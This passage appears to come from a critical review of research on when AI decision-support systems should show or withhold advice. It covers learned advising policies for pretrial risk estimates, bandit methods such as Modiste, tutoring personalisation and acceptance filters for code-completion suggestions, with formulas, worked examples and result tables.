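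The differences between policies are small for test sets of this size. One percentage point is two emails, so the apparent harm from constant advice is about six emails, and the policy's best improvement over no advice is about four. The researchers trained the policy five times but always tested it on the same items, so their confidence intervals don't account for chance variation in which items or people were sampled. Quoting the result for the best budget also overstates the policy's benefit, because a designer would have to choose the budget before seeing the test results.

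There is another reason to doubt that advice generally harms people on this task. The email judgements come from Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Their model classified 92.3% of the emails correctly, but they selected each participant's emails so that it was right on only 80% of them. In a separate experiment, they used the same model and the same 80% accuracy with a pool of 30 emails, and seeing the model's label raised people's accuracy from 76% to 81%. The average effect of advice can therefore change sign between two samples of the same kind of email.

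The benchmarks are also limited because the people in their data saw advice either on every case or on none, and might respond differently to advice that appears only sometimes. Giacchetta and colleagues addressed this with two user studies.

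## Advising policies trained on past human decisions

Three years before those studies, Noti and Chen trained an advising policy on decisions people had already made, then tested it live with new participants. As in Green and Chen's experiment, the participants estimated defendants' risk of being rearrested or missing court.

### How the policy works

The person first reads a defendant's profile and gives an estimate. A risk algorithm, trained on 47,141 released defendants, makes an estimate from the same profile without race and gender. The advising policy takes the profile and both estimates and predicts whether the algorithm's estimate is closer to the truth than the person's. If so, the person sees the algorithm's estimate and can adopt it, move partway toward it or ignore it. Otherwise, the person's first estimate stands.

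The policy is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its training data come from an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which 250 workers made 6,250 predictions about 500 defendants without seeing the algorithm. Noti and Chen labelled a prediction "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the worker's, and "don't advise" otherwise. A third of the predictions were labelled "advise". To give the forest more examples, Noti and Chen added copies of the defendants with slightly different ages and simulated further predictions, which brought the total to 81,058. They set the forest's threshold at 0.42 so that it would advise on a third of the training cases.

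Noti and Chen deliberately kept the algorithm separate from the advising policy. Training rewards the algorithm only for accurate estimates, so it doesn't favour distorted estimates that would shift people's decisions more.

### The experiment

Noti and Chen randomly assigned 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers to five arms. Each participant judged 50 defendants, for a total of 54,800 predictions. The quadratic score, the same one Green and Chen used, also determined each participant's bonus.

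| Arm | When the algorithm's estimate appeared | People | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | 258 | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Random | On randomly chosen cases | 200 | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always-on | After every first estimate | 220 | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Learned | When the policy predicted it was closer | 218 | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Omniscient | Whenever it really was closer | 200 | 0.825 | 0.653 |
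| Algorithm alone | | | 0.801 | about 0.602 |

The learned policy beat always-on advice on both scores. On the quadratic score it improved on always-on advice by 0.011, about a fifth of the improvement that always-on advice gave over people working alone. The policy showed advice on 37% of predictions. In about a third of those, the algorithm's estimate was not closer than the person's. The policy also withheld advice in about a third of the cases where the algorithm's estimate was closer.

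Noti and Chen treat the omniscient arm as the limit that a better policy could approach. But that arm relied on hindsight, as their reanalysis did. Its advice could even reveal the outcome, because a recommendation to lower an estimate appeared only if the defendant had committed no violation.

The random arm is meant to show that the choice of cases matters, but it displayed advice on only about 25% of predictions. Random advice raised the quadratic score by 0.036 over no advice. If that benefit grew in proportion to the number of displays, random advice at the learned policy's rate would have scored about 0.77. Good targeting may therefore have contributed less to the quadratic score than it appears from the table. On the linear score, the same calculation gives about 0.59, well below the learned policy's 0.622.

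When the algorithm disagreed with participants, those in the learned arm adopted its exact estimate 74% of the time, compared with 31% in the always-on arm. This may partly reflect a scarcity effect, in which people respond more strongly to advice they see less often. The learned arm's message also told participants that their prediction was "likely to have high error", whereas the random arm's message only stated the algorithm's estimate.

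### Why the two scores disagree

With the learned policy, people did better than the algorithm on the linear score and worse on the quadratic score. The linear score is

1 − |estimate − outcome|,

and it rewards extreme answers. Suppose a defendant has a 30% risk of a violation. An estimate of 30% has an expected linear score of 0.58, while an estimate of 0% has one of 0.70. The quadratic score reverses the order, with 0.79 for the honest estimate and 0.70 for 0%.

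Noti and Chen's algorithm was trained to maximise the quadratic score and never predicts 0%, whereas people often do. Answering 0% for every defendant would earn a linear score of about 0.68, higher than any arm of the experiment, including the omniscient one. The higher linear score of people with the policy is therefore poor evidence that they outperformed the algorithm. Noti and Chen describe the two as comparable overall, but the algorithm was 0.02 ahead on the quadratic score, which participants had a reason to maximise.

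### What the training labels miss

The labels record who was closer to the outcome, which is different from whether advice would help. Suppose again that a defendant's risk is 30% and the algorithm estimates it correctly. Two people start with different estimates:

| First estimate | Expected quadratic score | Score after adopting 30% | Chance that the algorithm is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 30% |
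| 60% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 70% |

Both people would gain equally from the advice. But the algorithm's estimate is closer to the outcome than the first person's only if the defendant commits a violation, and closer than the second person's only if the defendant doesn't. A policy that had learned these chances perfectly, with a threshold of 0.42, would advise only the second person. Since most defendants commit no violation, labels based on whose estimate was closer favour advice that lowers an estimate over advice that raises one.

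The labels also come from people who never saw the algorithm, so they contain no information about how anyone responds to its advice.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed violations

The participants' errors fit this bias in the labels. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as a judgement of high risk. With the learned policy, participants judged 23% of the defendants who committed no violation to be high-risk, compared with 38% when advice was always shown. But they also judged 51% of the defendants who did commit a violation to be low-risk, compared with 42% when advice was always shown. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against missed court dates and new crimes.

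The benefits were unequal between white and black defendants. The false-positive rate fell from 30% to 13% for white defendants and from 46% to 32% for black defendants. The false-negative rate rose from 51% to 55% for white defendants, which was not a significant change, and from 39% to 50% for black defendants.

Noti and Chen combine these differences into one measure of disparity. Let *v* be the share of defendants who commit a violation. The measure is

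(1 − *v*)(FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants) + *v*(FNR for white defendants − FNR for black defendants),

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. A higher value means that errors favour white defendants more. It was 0.145 with the learned policy and 0.152 with always-on advice, but only 0.094 with no advice. The algorithm alone had the highest disparity, even though it did not use race and the participants could see it. The learned policy therefore gave people more accurate estimates than always-on advice at a similar level of disparity, but left them with more disparity than if they had worked alone.

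The learned policy did remove one bias in how people used the advice. When people always saw the advice, an algorithmic estimate higher than their own influenced them more if the defendant was black. Noti and Chen found no such difference when the learned policy chose when to show the advice.

### Imitating the algorithm

People who constantly see an algorithm's estimates may start to copy them before it gives any advice. Without advice, participants estimated a risk of 0% in 10.5% of their predictions. In the always-on arm, only 2.2% of first estimates were 0%, compared with 11.0% in the learned arm. Noti and Chen see the learned policy as preserving a human strength, because people's estimates of 0% scored better than their estimates in general. A simpler explanation is that the policy would seldom show advice after an answer of 0%, because the algorithm's estimate is always above 0% and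 so is closer only when the defendant commits a violation.

Participants' first estimates were also at least as accurate as the algorithm's more often in the learned arm (62.5% of the time) than with always-on advice (58.0%) or no advice (52.5%). Among the arms with a realistic policy, this share rose significantly during the session only in the learned arm. But a person can raise the share just by giving lower estimates, and Noti and Chen found only a weak improvement when they compared first estimates with the actual outcomes.

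These results come from laypeople who read seven facts about each defendant, and Noti and Chen caution that experts may behave differently. A court would also struggle to use this training method, since a judge's past decisions record bail or release rather than a percentage. Requiring a first estimate also limits how much time the policy can save. Participants took about 20 minutes to complete the session with the learned policy, the same as with no advice and three minutes less than with always-on advice.

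### Accounting for acceptance and the cost of disagreement

Wolczynski and colleagues designed an adviser called TeamRules that predicts whether a person will accept advice and takes into account the effort of considering it. It handles yes-or-no decisions and, like Noti and Chen's policy, acts after the person has given a first answer. The person also reports how confident they are. A model trained on their past responses uses their confidence and the AI's to estimate the chance *a* that they would accept a recommendation that contradicts their answer.

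Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, give the fuller version of the rule. Let *q* be the chance that the contradicting recommendation is right. Only one of the two answers can be right, so without advice the person is wrong with probability *q*. Let α be the cost of one contradiction, measured in errors. If all errors are equally serious, the adviser should speak up when

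*a*(2*q* − 1) > α.

For example, suppose the recommendation is 80% likely to be right and ten contradictions are as bad as one error, so α is 0.1. If the person has a 50% chance of accepting the recommendation, the expected benefit is 0.30, which is above α, so the adviser should show it. If the chance is only 10%, the benefit is 0.06, which is below α, so the adviser should not show it. The rule assumes that, at given levels of confidence, people accept correct and wrong advice equally often.

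TeamRules also learns what to recommend. It starts with no advice and builds a set of if-then rules by repeatedly adding, removing or replacing one, mostly keeping changes that lower the expected loss. Each recommendation comes with a confidence figure, the share of training cases where its rule was right. Because people accept confident advice more often, the search favours rules reliable enough to change the particular person's mind, even if they cover fewer cases.

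### Tests on simulated experts

In their 2022 tests, Wolczynski and colleagues compared TeamRules with ordinary rules that gave advice on every case. The decision-makers were simulated, and differed in whether they accepted advice where their own judgement was weak or where it was strong. These are the error rates on loan applications when contradictions cost nothing:

| When the simulated person accepts advice | Alone | With TeamRules | With advice on every case |
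|---|---|---|---|
| Only where they are weak | 22.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Mostly where they are weak | 22.9% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Only where they are strong | 22.0% | 22.0% | 41.2% |

TeamRules mainly protected people who take advice badly. For the person in the last row, it learned to stay silent, while constant advice nearly doubled that person's error rate. Someone who accepted advice only where they needed it did slightly better with constant advice than with TeamRules.

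These results assume that the system can predict exactly when each person will accept advice. Wolczynski and colleagues also tested TeamRules using models of acceptance trained on less and less data. TeamRules generally still beat a method that ignored acceptance, even when the models were only 60% to 85% accurate, depending on the setting.

The 2024 paper simulates a doctor who diagnoses heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women but is 97.5% confident about both. These figures imply that about one patient in twelve is a woman, yet 65% of the advice in which TeamRules contradicted the doctor was about women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept TeamRules' advice about women as the advice of a standard adviser trained only for accuracy. The standard adviser contradicted the doctor more often, gave less reliable advice when it did, and left the doctor worse off once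 the penalty for contradictions was included.

In another simulation, a missed case of heart disease counts three times as much as a false diagnosis. TeamRules corrected 70% of the doctor's missed cases, compared with 26% for the standard adviser. But it also increased the doctor's total errors by about 18%, almost entirely by leading them to diagnose healthy patients with the disease. This follows from the chosen weights, under which a policy can meet its objective while causing the person to make more errors.

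Wolczynski and colleagues also tested a variant of Noti and Chen's approach, which advises whenever the AI is more likely than the human to be right. It ignores both whether the human will accept the advice and the penalty for contradicting them. The variant sometimes did worse than the human alone, but the comparison favours TeamRules because the evaluation penalises contradictions, which the variant was not designed to limit.

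The larger weakness is that neither paper's tests involved real people. The simulated experts in the 2024 paper follow a fixed formula based on earlier research into how people weigh confidence. More than 90% of the time, the adviser's model of them ranked a recommendation they would accept above one they would reject. Real people are harder to predict, and when Wolczynski and colleagues made the simulated experts deviate from the model, the benefit shrank. At high contradiction costs, the advice could become harmful. They recommend testing each adviser with its user on practice cases and switching it off if it doesn't help.

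### Estimating accuracy before the person answers

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimate a person's chance of being right on the current case from how that person decided earlier cases, and compare it with the AI's confidence. The person therefore doesn't have to answer the current case first. People in the study used five facts about someone, such as age and occupation, to judge whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

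Each participant first judged 20 profiles alone. The system fitted a decision tree to these answers and turned it into if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For a new profile, it finds the ten most similar profiles with known answers and applies the participant's rules to them. The estimated chance of being right is

(1/10) Σ [*wᵢcᵢ* + (1 − *wᵢ*) × 0.5],

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the rules give the right answer for profile *i* and 0 otherwise. The weight *wᵢ* is close to 1 for a very similar profile and falls towards 0 for a distant one, so distant profiles pull the estimate towards a coin toss.

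In a check with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 80.7% of their later decisions and the uncorrected rules predicted 77.5%, but the difference was not significant. Ma and colleagues then looked at cases where only the person or only the AI was right. Their method identified which one was right in 76.4% of these cases, compared with 66.7% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone.

In the main experiment, 293 people completed the task and 289 passed the attention checks. They judged 20 further profiles under one of five conditions. The AI was right on 70% of these profiles.

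| Condition | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59 | 72.1% |
| AI recommendation and confidence on every case | 59 | 72.0% |
| The same recommendation, with both estimated chances of being right | 59 | 75.8% |
| Person answers first if they are more likely to be right, AI first if not | 56 | 76.7% |
| Recommendation hidden if the person is more likely to be right | 56 | 75.4% |

All three new designs did better than both the average person alone and the AI alone, so they achieved complementarity. But the gains were less than one extra correct answer in 20. Only the design that changed the order of answers differed significantly from always-on advice at the 5% level.

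Only the last condition withheld recommendations. When it hid one, participants still saw an explanation of which facts had influenced the AI. This condition greatly reduced agreement with the AI when the AI was wrong. But when the system judged the person more likely to be right and the AI was actually correct, participants who couldn't see the recommendation were less accurate than those in the other two new conditions.

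Hiding some recommendations may also have affected how participants responded to the ones they saw. Ma and colleagues suspect that participants grew used to working alone and became sceptical of the AI. In the condition that displayed both estimates, about a quarter of participants said they ignored them, and some doubted that a system could measure their ability at all.

This policy, like Noti and Chen's, compares accuracies without predicting how the person will respond to the advice. It also kept each participant's rules fixed throughout the 20 assisted cases, which would be harder to justify over months of use.

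## Bandit policies that learn what each user needs

Ma and colleagues' system needed 20 unaided decisions from each participant before it could help them, and TeamRules needs a record of how its user has responded to advice. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that it is unrealistic to collect such data for every new user and every form of help. Their tool, Modiste, starts with no information about the user and learns while the user works.

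Modiste uses a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks an action for each case and improves its choices using only the results of the actions it picked. In Modiste, the actions are forms of support, such as showing a model's prediction or showing nothing.

### The learning loop

Each round has five steps:

1. A case arrives, described by a list of numbers *x*.
2. Modiste chooses a form of support *a*.
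3. The person sees the case and the support, and answers.
4. Modiste checks the answer and records the error ℓ, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
5. Modiste updates its estimate of how often this person makes errors on similar cases with that support.

The ideal policy would always choose the form of support that makes this person least likely to err. If the only options are advice and no advice, that means showing advice whenever the gain is positive. But Modiste gets no data on how the person would have answered with a different form of support. If it always chose the option that looked best so far, one unlucky answer could permanently rule out a useful form of support. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an option it has little data on.

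Bhatt and colleagues tried two versions. The first, LinUCB, assumes that the chance of an error is a linear function of *x*. For each form of support it keeps a matrix *A*, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector *b*, which starts at zero. After each round it updates them for the support it used:

*A* ← *A* + *xx*ᵀ and *b* ← *b* + ℓ*x*.

The estimated error on a new case is θ · *x*, where θ = *A*⁻¹*b*. LinUCB chooses the support with the lowest value of

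θ · *x* − α√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*).

The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the person sees more similar cases with that support. The constant α, which was 1 in the user study, controls how much the policy explores.

The nearest-neighbour version does not assume linearity. It finds the eight earlier cases most similar to the new one and calculates the person's error rate on those cases under each form of support. For the first 25 rounds, it chooses a form of support at random. After that, it chooses the form with the lowest error rate 90% of the time and a random form the other 10%.

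### Six rounds with one user

Suppose a user is strong in mathematics and weak in biology, and Modiste can either show a language model's answer or show nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *x* record only the topic, with (1, 0) for mathematics and (0, 1) for biology. If the person has had a form of support *n* times on a topic, LinUCB's score for it on that topic is then

errors / (*n* + 1) − 1 / √(*n* + 1).

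The lower score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Round | Topic | Score for no support | Score for the model | Choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics | −1.00 | −1.00 | Model, by coin toss | Wrong |
| 2 | Mathematics | −1.00 | −0.21 | No support | Right |
| 3 | Biology | −1.00 | −1.00 | No support, by coin toss | Wrong |
| 4 | Biology | −0.21 | −1.00 | Model | Right |
| 5 | Mathematics | −0.71 | −0.21 | No support | Right |
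| 6 | Biology | −0.21 | −0.71 | Model | Wrong |

After round 6, the model's score in biology is −0.24, still lower than −0.21, so the user will see the model again on the next biology question.

The policy's pattern is sensible but rests on very little evidence. If the user keeps answering mathematics questions correctly, LinUCB won't show the model on that topic again until they have given 23 correct answers without it. Sessions in the user study contained only 15 mathematics questions, so one bad answer in the first round could have kept the model hidden on that topic for the rest of the session.

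Modiste receives each question as a point on a two-dimensional map, where questions on the same topic lie close together. Bhatt and colleagues computed these points from the text of the questions. A person's errors may not change linearly across the map, and the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste generally did better than LinUCB.

### Simulated users

To find out who would benefit, Bhatt and colleagues first measured how 20 people performed with each form of support, then simulated users with the same error rates. Ten people answered multiple-choice questions on four topics, with or without a language model's answer. The other ten identified animals in pictures, with no support, a model's prediction, or a chart of the labels about 50 other people had given the picture.

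The simulated users fell into three groups. Some performed about equally well with any form of support, some did best with the same form on every case, and the rest needed different forms in different areas. The table shows how many more errors per 100 decisions users made than they would have with the best possible policy, measured over the last 10 of 100 rounds.

| Policy | Questions, one support always best | Questions, best support varies | Pictures, best support varies |
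|---|---|---|---|
| Never any support | 18 | 22 | 50 |
| Always the model | 18 | 12 | 35 |
| Always other people's labels | | | 27 |
| One policy for everyone | 19 | 12 | 15 |
| Modiste, LinUCB | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Modiste, nearest neighbour | 5 | 5 | 8 |

In the first column, never showing the model and always showing it are equally bad on average, because some of these users did best with the model and others without it. Modiste could learn which kind of user it had, but the fixed policies' results varied so much from user to user that the differences in this column were not statistically significant. The nearest-neighbour version's advantage was significant only where the best support varied.

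### The test with 80 people

Bhatt and colleagues then tested Modiste on 80 online participants. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 pictures each. The researchers had distorted every picture except those of birds, so participants needed help with the rest. The model was always right about deer and cats and always wrong about the other animals. Other people's labels were useful only for horses and frogs. With the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste, participants made significantly fewer errors on the last ten pictures than with any other policy, including one that treated everyone the same.

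This task gives clearer evidence for matching support to the case than for matching it to the person. Every participant needed much the same help with the same animal, so a good enough common policy should have worked for all of them. The common policy was a majority vote of policies learned from ten pilot participants, and it may have been a poor one. Each policy also had only five participants, so each result rests on 50 decisions.

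The other 50 participants each answered 60 questions. The language model, an OpenAI system from 2022, was right on 89% of the questions in biology, 87% in US foreign policy and 91% in computer science. The researchers deliberately lowered its accuracy in mathematics to 29%. Participants did better with either version of Modiste than working alone, but no better than when they were always shown the model's advice. Most participants did better with the model overall. Modiste often learned to hide the advice on mathematics questions from people who were good at them, but this brought no measurable improvement on average.

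One reason may be that people could already tell when to ignore the model, so a policy that hid its bad advice added little. Participants knew the topic of each question and learned after every answer whether they and the model had been right. One participant wrote that they had stopped agreeing with the model on mathematics, where they could check its work, but relied on it heavily for everything else.

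Others found this harder, and one participant admitted to sometimes trusting the model too much. Bhatt and colleagues measured how often each person agreed with the support when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. People who did this more often tended to make fewer errors with Modiste (the correlation was −0.47 for the nearest-neighbour version and −0.59 for LinUCB). The researchers conclude that Modiste worked less well for people who relied on support inappropriately. But such people would probably make more errors under any policy, so the correlations do not show that Modiste chose worse support for them.

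### What the learning costs

While a bandit explores, some users get worse support than they would have had without it. The nearest-neighbour version chose at random for 25 of the 60 questions. If seeing the model would lower someone's error rate by 30 percentage points on every question, random choice would leave them without it on about 12 of those 25 and cause about four extra mistakes. Always showing the model would avoid these mistakes, and the bandit can't make up for them later, because the best it can learn for this person is to always show the model. Bhatt and colleagues compared policies on the last ten decisions only, which leaves these mistakes out.

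Even after exploring, the bandit has little data. Sixty questions spread over four topics and two forms of support give fewer than eight decisions for each combination. If someone is right 80% of the time with one form of support and 60% with the other, then after seven decisions with each, the worse form would have the better record about one time in eight, and the two would tie about one time in six. More options make the problem worse. In simulations with five forms of support for the pictures, the nearest-neighbour version's error rate was still 14% after 100 rounds and fell to 11% by round 250.

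A policy that learns during use also needs to receive the right answer soon after each decision. Bhatt and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, and it would rule out bail decisions and many medical ones. If the answers arrive months later, the user will have made hundreds of decisions before the policy can improve.

Running the bandit on old decisions first would spare users some of its early mistakes. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, recommend doing this to choose an algorithm. They tested three kinds of bandit on recorded decisions from earlier experiments. Their bandits estimate the best answer from the case and the opinions of the person and the AI, but don't choose what to show.

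Henrique and Santos ran a bandit based on decision trees on the always-on arm of Noti and Chen's experiment. It probably learned to answer 0% for every defendant, which would be useless as advice to a court. The bandit earned a linear score of 0.677, about what that answer would earn, compared with 0.578 for the participants. Its total was also identical in all 100 runs, although Henrique and Santos shuffled the cases each time.

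### Faster starts for new users

A system can also help a new user by working out which of a few known types they belong to. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during a session but that personality questionnaires barely predicted it. The system would therefore have to observe the person at work to identify their type.

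Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, measured over-reliance with probe questions, on which the AI deliberately gives a wrong recommendation. Participants had 20 minutes to solve as many logic puzzles as possible, each about prescribing medicine for a fictional alien. After two probes, the researchers could predict with over 90% accuracy whether someone belonged to the half of participants who over-relied more. They then applied a policy designed for that half from earlier data. For instance, people who over-relied did not see recommendations the AI was uncertain about.

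The tailored policy raised accuracy among people who over-relied. People who didn't over-rely did about equally well under every policy, apparently because they engaged more with the puzzles and any help they saw. This approach needs far less exploration than Modiste, but it can only choose among policies someone has already designed. It also requires showing people advice the designer knows is wrong, which in a hospital would be acceptable only on practice cases.

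Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who had always seen the recommendation before answering learned to use it differently from people who had seen a mixture of formats. This suggests a problem for bandits in general, because a standard contextual bandit assumes that the effect of support on one case doesn't depend on what the person saw earlier. If that assumption is false, the random mixture of support during exploration can teach people habits they would not form under the final policy, and estimates from that period may be misleading.

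Bandits can also learn faster by sharing information between cases or people. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) considers tasks where, at any level of human confidence, the right answer is more likely to be "yes" when the AI is more confident in "yes". A result at one level of AI confidence therefore helps the algorithm estimate results at higher and lower levels. On recorded human decisions, algorithms that used this pattern made fewer mistakes while learning than a standard bandit in three of four tasks. *Adaptively Grouped Contextual Bandits for Heterogeneous Human-AI Decision Making* tunes the length of prediction sets by pooling data from similar users, and separates users only when the data show important differences between them.

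### When tailoring to the person pays

If shortage of data were the only obstacle, personalised policies should do well in a very large system. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied an online tutor for school science. When a student answers a question incorrectly, the tutor can show a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, some other help or nothing. The student then tries again. The tutor first chose at random, which gave the researchers results from over 23 million choices across about one million students.

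They used these to learn which help worked best for each question, on average across all students. They compared this common policy with choosing help at random in 166,000 live practice sessions. In biology, the share of correct second attempts rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions completed successfully rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. The policy sometimes showed no help, because some of the help that experts had written was no better than showing nothing.

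Schmucker and colleagues then asked whether tailoring the help to each student would work even better. They used records from 420,000 students, including estimates of ability, response times and past accuracy. For each of about 7,500 pieces of help, they trained a model to predict which students would benefit from it more than from the help that was best on average. Tailoring significantly improved students' second attempts for only three of these pieces of help, and their estimated ability for only one.

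The effects of help did vary between students, but that isn't enough for tailoring to pay. Let *g* be the benefit to a particular student of one kind of help compared with another. The most that a tailored policy can add to the best common policy is

E[max(0, *g*)] − max(0, E[*g*]),

where E means the average over students. Suppose a hint raises the success rate of weaker students by 20 percentage points and that of stronger students by 5, and the two groups are equally large. Everyone should get the hint, so tailoring adds nothing. If the hint instead lowers the stronger students' success rate by 5 points, the common policy gains 7.5 points on average and the tailored policy gains 10. Tailoring pays only when the best choice differs between people, and even then the benefit may be too small to survive errors in predicting who is who.

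Choosing when to show advice can be valuable even if every user gets the same policy, but a separate policy for each user is worthwhile only if advice on the same case helps some users and harms others. This is more likely when users differ greatly in skill or in how they respond to advice.

The tutoring result does not rule out smaller benefits from tailoring. Schmucker and colleagues tested each piece of help separately, often with only hundreds of students, and tested the tailored policies only on recorded data. Most of the questions required simple recall, and the researchers suggest that students' needs may differ more when questions require deeper understanding.

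A live trial with 770 students in Taipei had a more encouraging result. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tailored the difficulty of practice problems in a five-month programming course. They used reinforcement learning, which extends bandits to situations where each action changes the person's later state, in this case what the student knows. The system made an initial estimate for each student from a survey and data from an earlier pilot. It updated the estimate after every problem, using whether the answers were right, the number of serious attempts, and the quality of the student's conversations with a chatbot.

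Students with the tailored sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the control group in a final exam taken without AI. The gain was about 0.22 among beginners and almost zero among students who already had some skill in the programming language. The control group followed a standard sequence from easy to hard, which the researchers had not optimised. A better sequence given to every student, perhaps one designed for beginners, might have achieved some of the same gain.

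## Filters that show a suggestion when the user is likely to accept it

A bandit such as Modiste needs feedback on whether each decision was right. Many commercial products never get this feedback, but they immediately detect whether the user accepted a suggestion. Some therefore predict acceptance and hide suggestions that the user would probably reject. Code-completion tools are the main example. They show the suggested next piece of code in grey, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it.

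### When an assistant should interrupt

The reasoning behind these filters dates to 1999. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. For each email the user opened, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that they wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or do nothing.

Let *b* be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, and *c* the cost of acting when they don't. Acting is better than doing nothing when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that *p* must exceed the threshold

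*p** = *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If wanted help saves 8 seconds and an unwanted interruption wastes 2, the threshold for showing a suggestion is a 20% chance that the user will accept it. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted interruption wastes 8 seconds, the threshold rises to 50%. It falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by not getting help.

LookOut could also ask users whether they wanted help. Asking is less useful than acting when the user wants help, but it is less annoying when they don't. For example, if asking saves 6 seconds when the user wants help and wastes 1 second when they don't, LookOut should do nothing when the probability that they want help is below 14%, ask when it is between 14% and 33%, and act when it is above 33%. Users could click an icon to call LookOut when it had wrongly stayed silent.

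### The threshold for a code suggestion

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, apply this reasoning to the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and measure costs and benefits in the programmer's time. Let *P* be the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion, *V* the time they take to check it and *L* the time they wait for it. Writing the code by hand takes *W*, and editing an accepted suggestion takes *E*. If seeing and rejecting a suggestion doesn't change how long the code takes to write, showing the suggestion saves an average of

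*P*(*W* − *E*) − *V* − *L*.

The tool should therefore show it when *P* is greater than (*V* + *L*) / (*W* − *E*).

For example, suppose there is no wait, checking takes 3 seconds, writing the code takes 20 and editing takes 5. An accepted suggestion saves 12 seconds and a rejected one wastes 3, so the threshold is 20%. If the code would take only 8 seconds to write and 2 to edit, the threshold is 50%. The right threshold varies between suggestions.

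Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They therefore predicted only whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, and they set fixed cutoffs so that programmers would have rejected a given share of the hidden suggestions, such as 95%.

### What a filter would have hidden

The data cover 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions in two weeks and accepted about a fifth of them. The model predicts acceptance from the code, the suggestion, the programmer's last five actions and details of the last five suggestions. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it ranks the accepted one higher 78% of the time. Without information about the suggestion itself, this falls to 63%. To save computing time, the filter first predicts acceptance without generating a suggestion. It generates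 the suggestion and predicts again only if the first prediction is too uncertain.

| Filter | Suggestions hidden | Hidden suggestions that users had rejected | Accepted suggestions lost | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | 0% | 22.5% |
| Cautious | 25.3% | 94.7% | 6% | 28% |
| Aggressive | 52.9% | 91.3% | 20% | 38% |

The losses and the new acceptance rates follow from the other figures. Mozannar and colleagues give a higher acceptance rate for the aggressive filter, 45.6%, because their formula mistakenly subtracts only 4.6% of the accepted suggestions. The accepted suggestions that the filter hides make up 4.6% of all suggestions.

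Programmers would have rejected 91% of the suggestions that the aggressive filter hides, but it also hides a fifth of the suggestions they would have accepted. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut for seeing hidden suggestions. They caution that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, and that they did not test whether the filter made anyone more productive.

### Filters in working products

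*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that predicts acceptance from signals such as typing speed, pauses, undos and recent responses to suggestions, without reading the programmer's code. On recorded data, it blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that users had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. When the researchers installed it in a tool at their research centre, it blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

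The filter's accuracy on recorded data can explain only part of this rise, up to about 27%. Users also accepted 22 suggestions per 100 requests with the filter, compared with 18 before, even though a filter can only remove suggestions. People may have become more receptive when the tool interrupted them less. But Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods instead of randomising, and only nine people used the tool regularly, so the users' tasks or experience may also have changed.

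de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, report randomised tests at JetBrains, which makes programming software. They tested a filter that hides generated suggestions and a trigger that decides whether to generate one at all. The table shows relative changes, with an asterisk for those that were not statistically significant.

| Test | Users | Acceptance rate | Rate of explicit cancellation | Share of code written by completion |
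|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

The filters greatly increased the acceptance rate, but users probably got less of their code from the tool. The fall in the last column was uncertain for each filter, but every filter showed one, and the falls match the tests on recorded data. A higher acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of a better tool, because a filter can raise it just by showing fewer suggestions.

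The trigger's cutoff should have blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think users created more opportunities for suggestions by changing how they worked, which tests on recorded data can't capture.

### Training the model to stay silent

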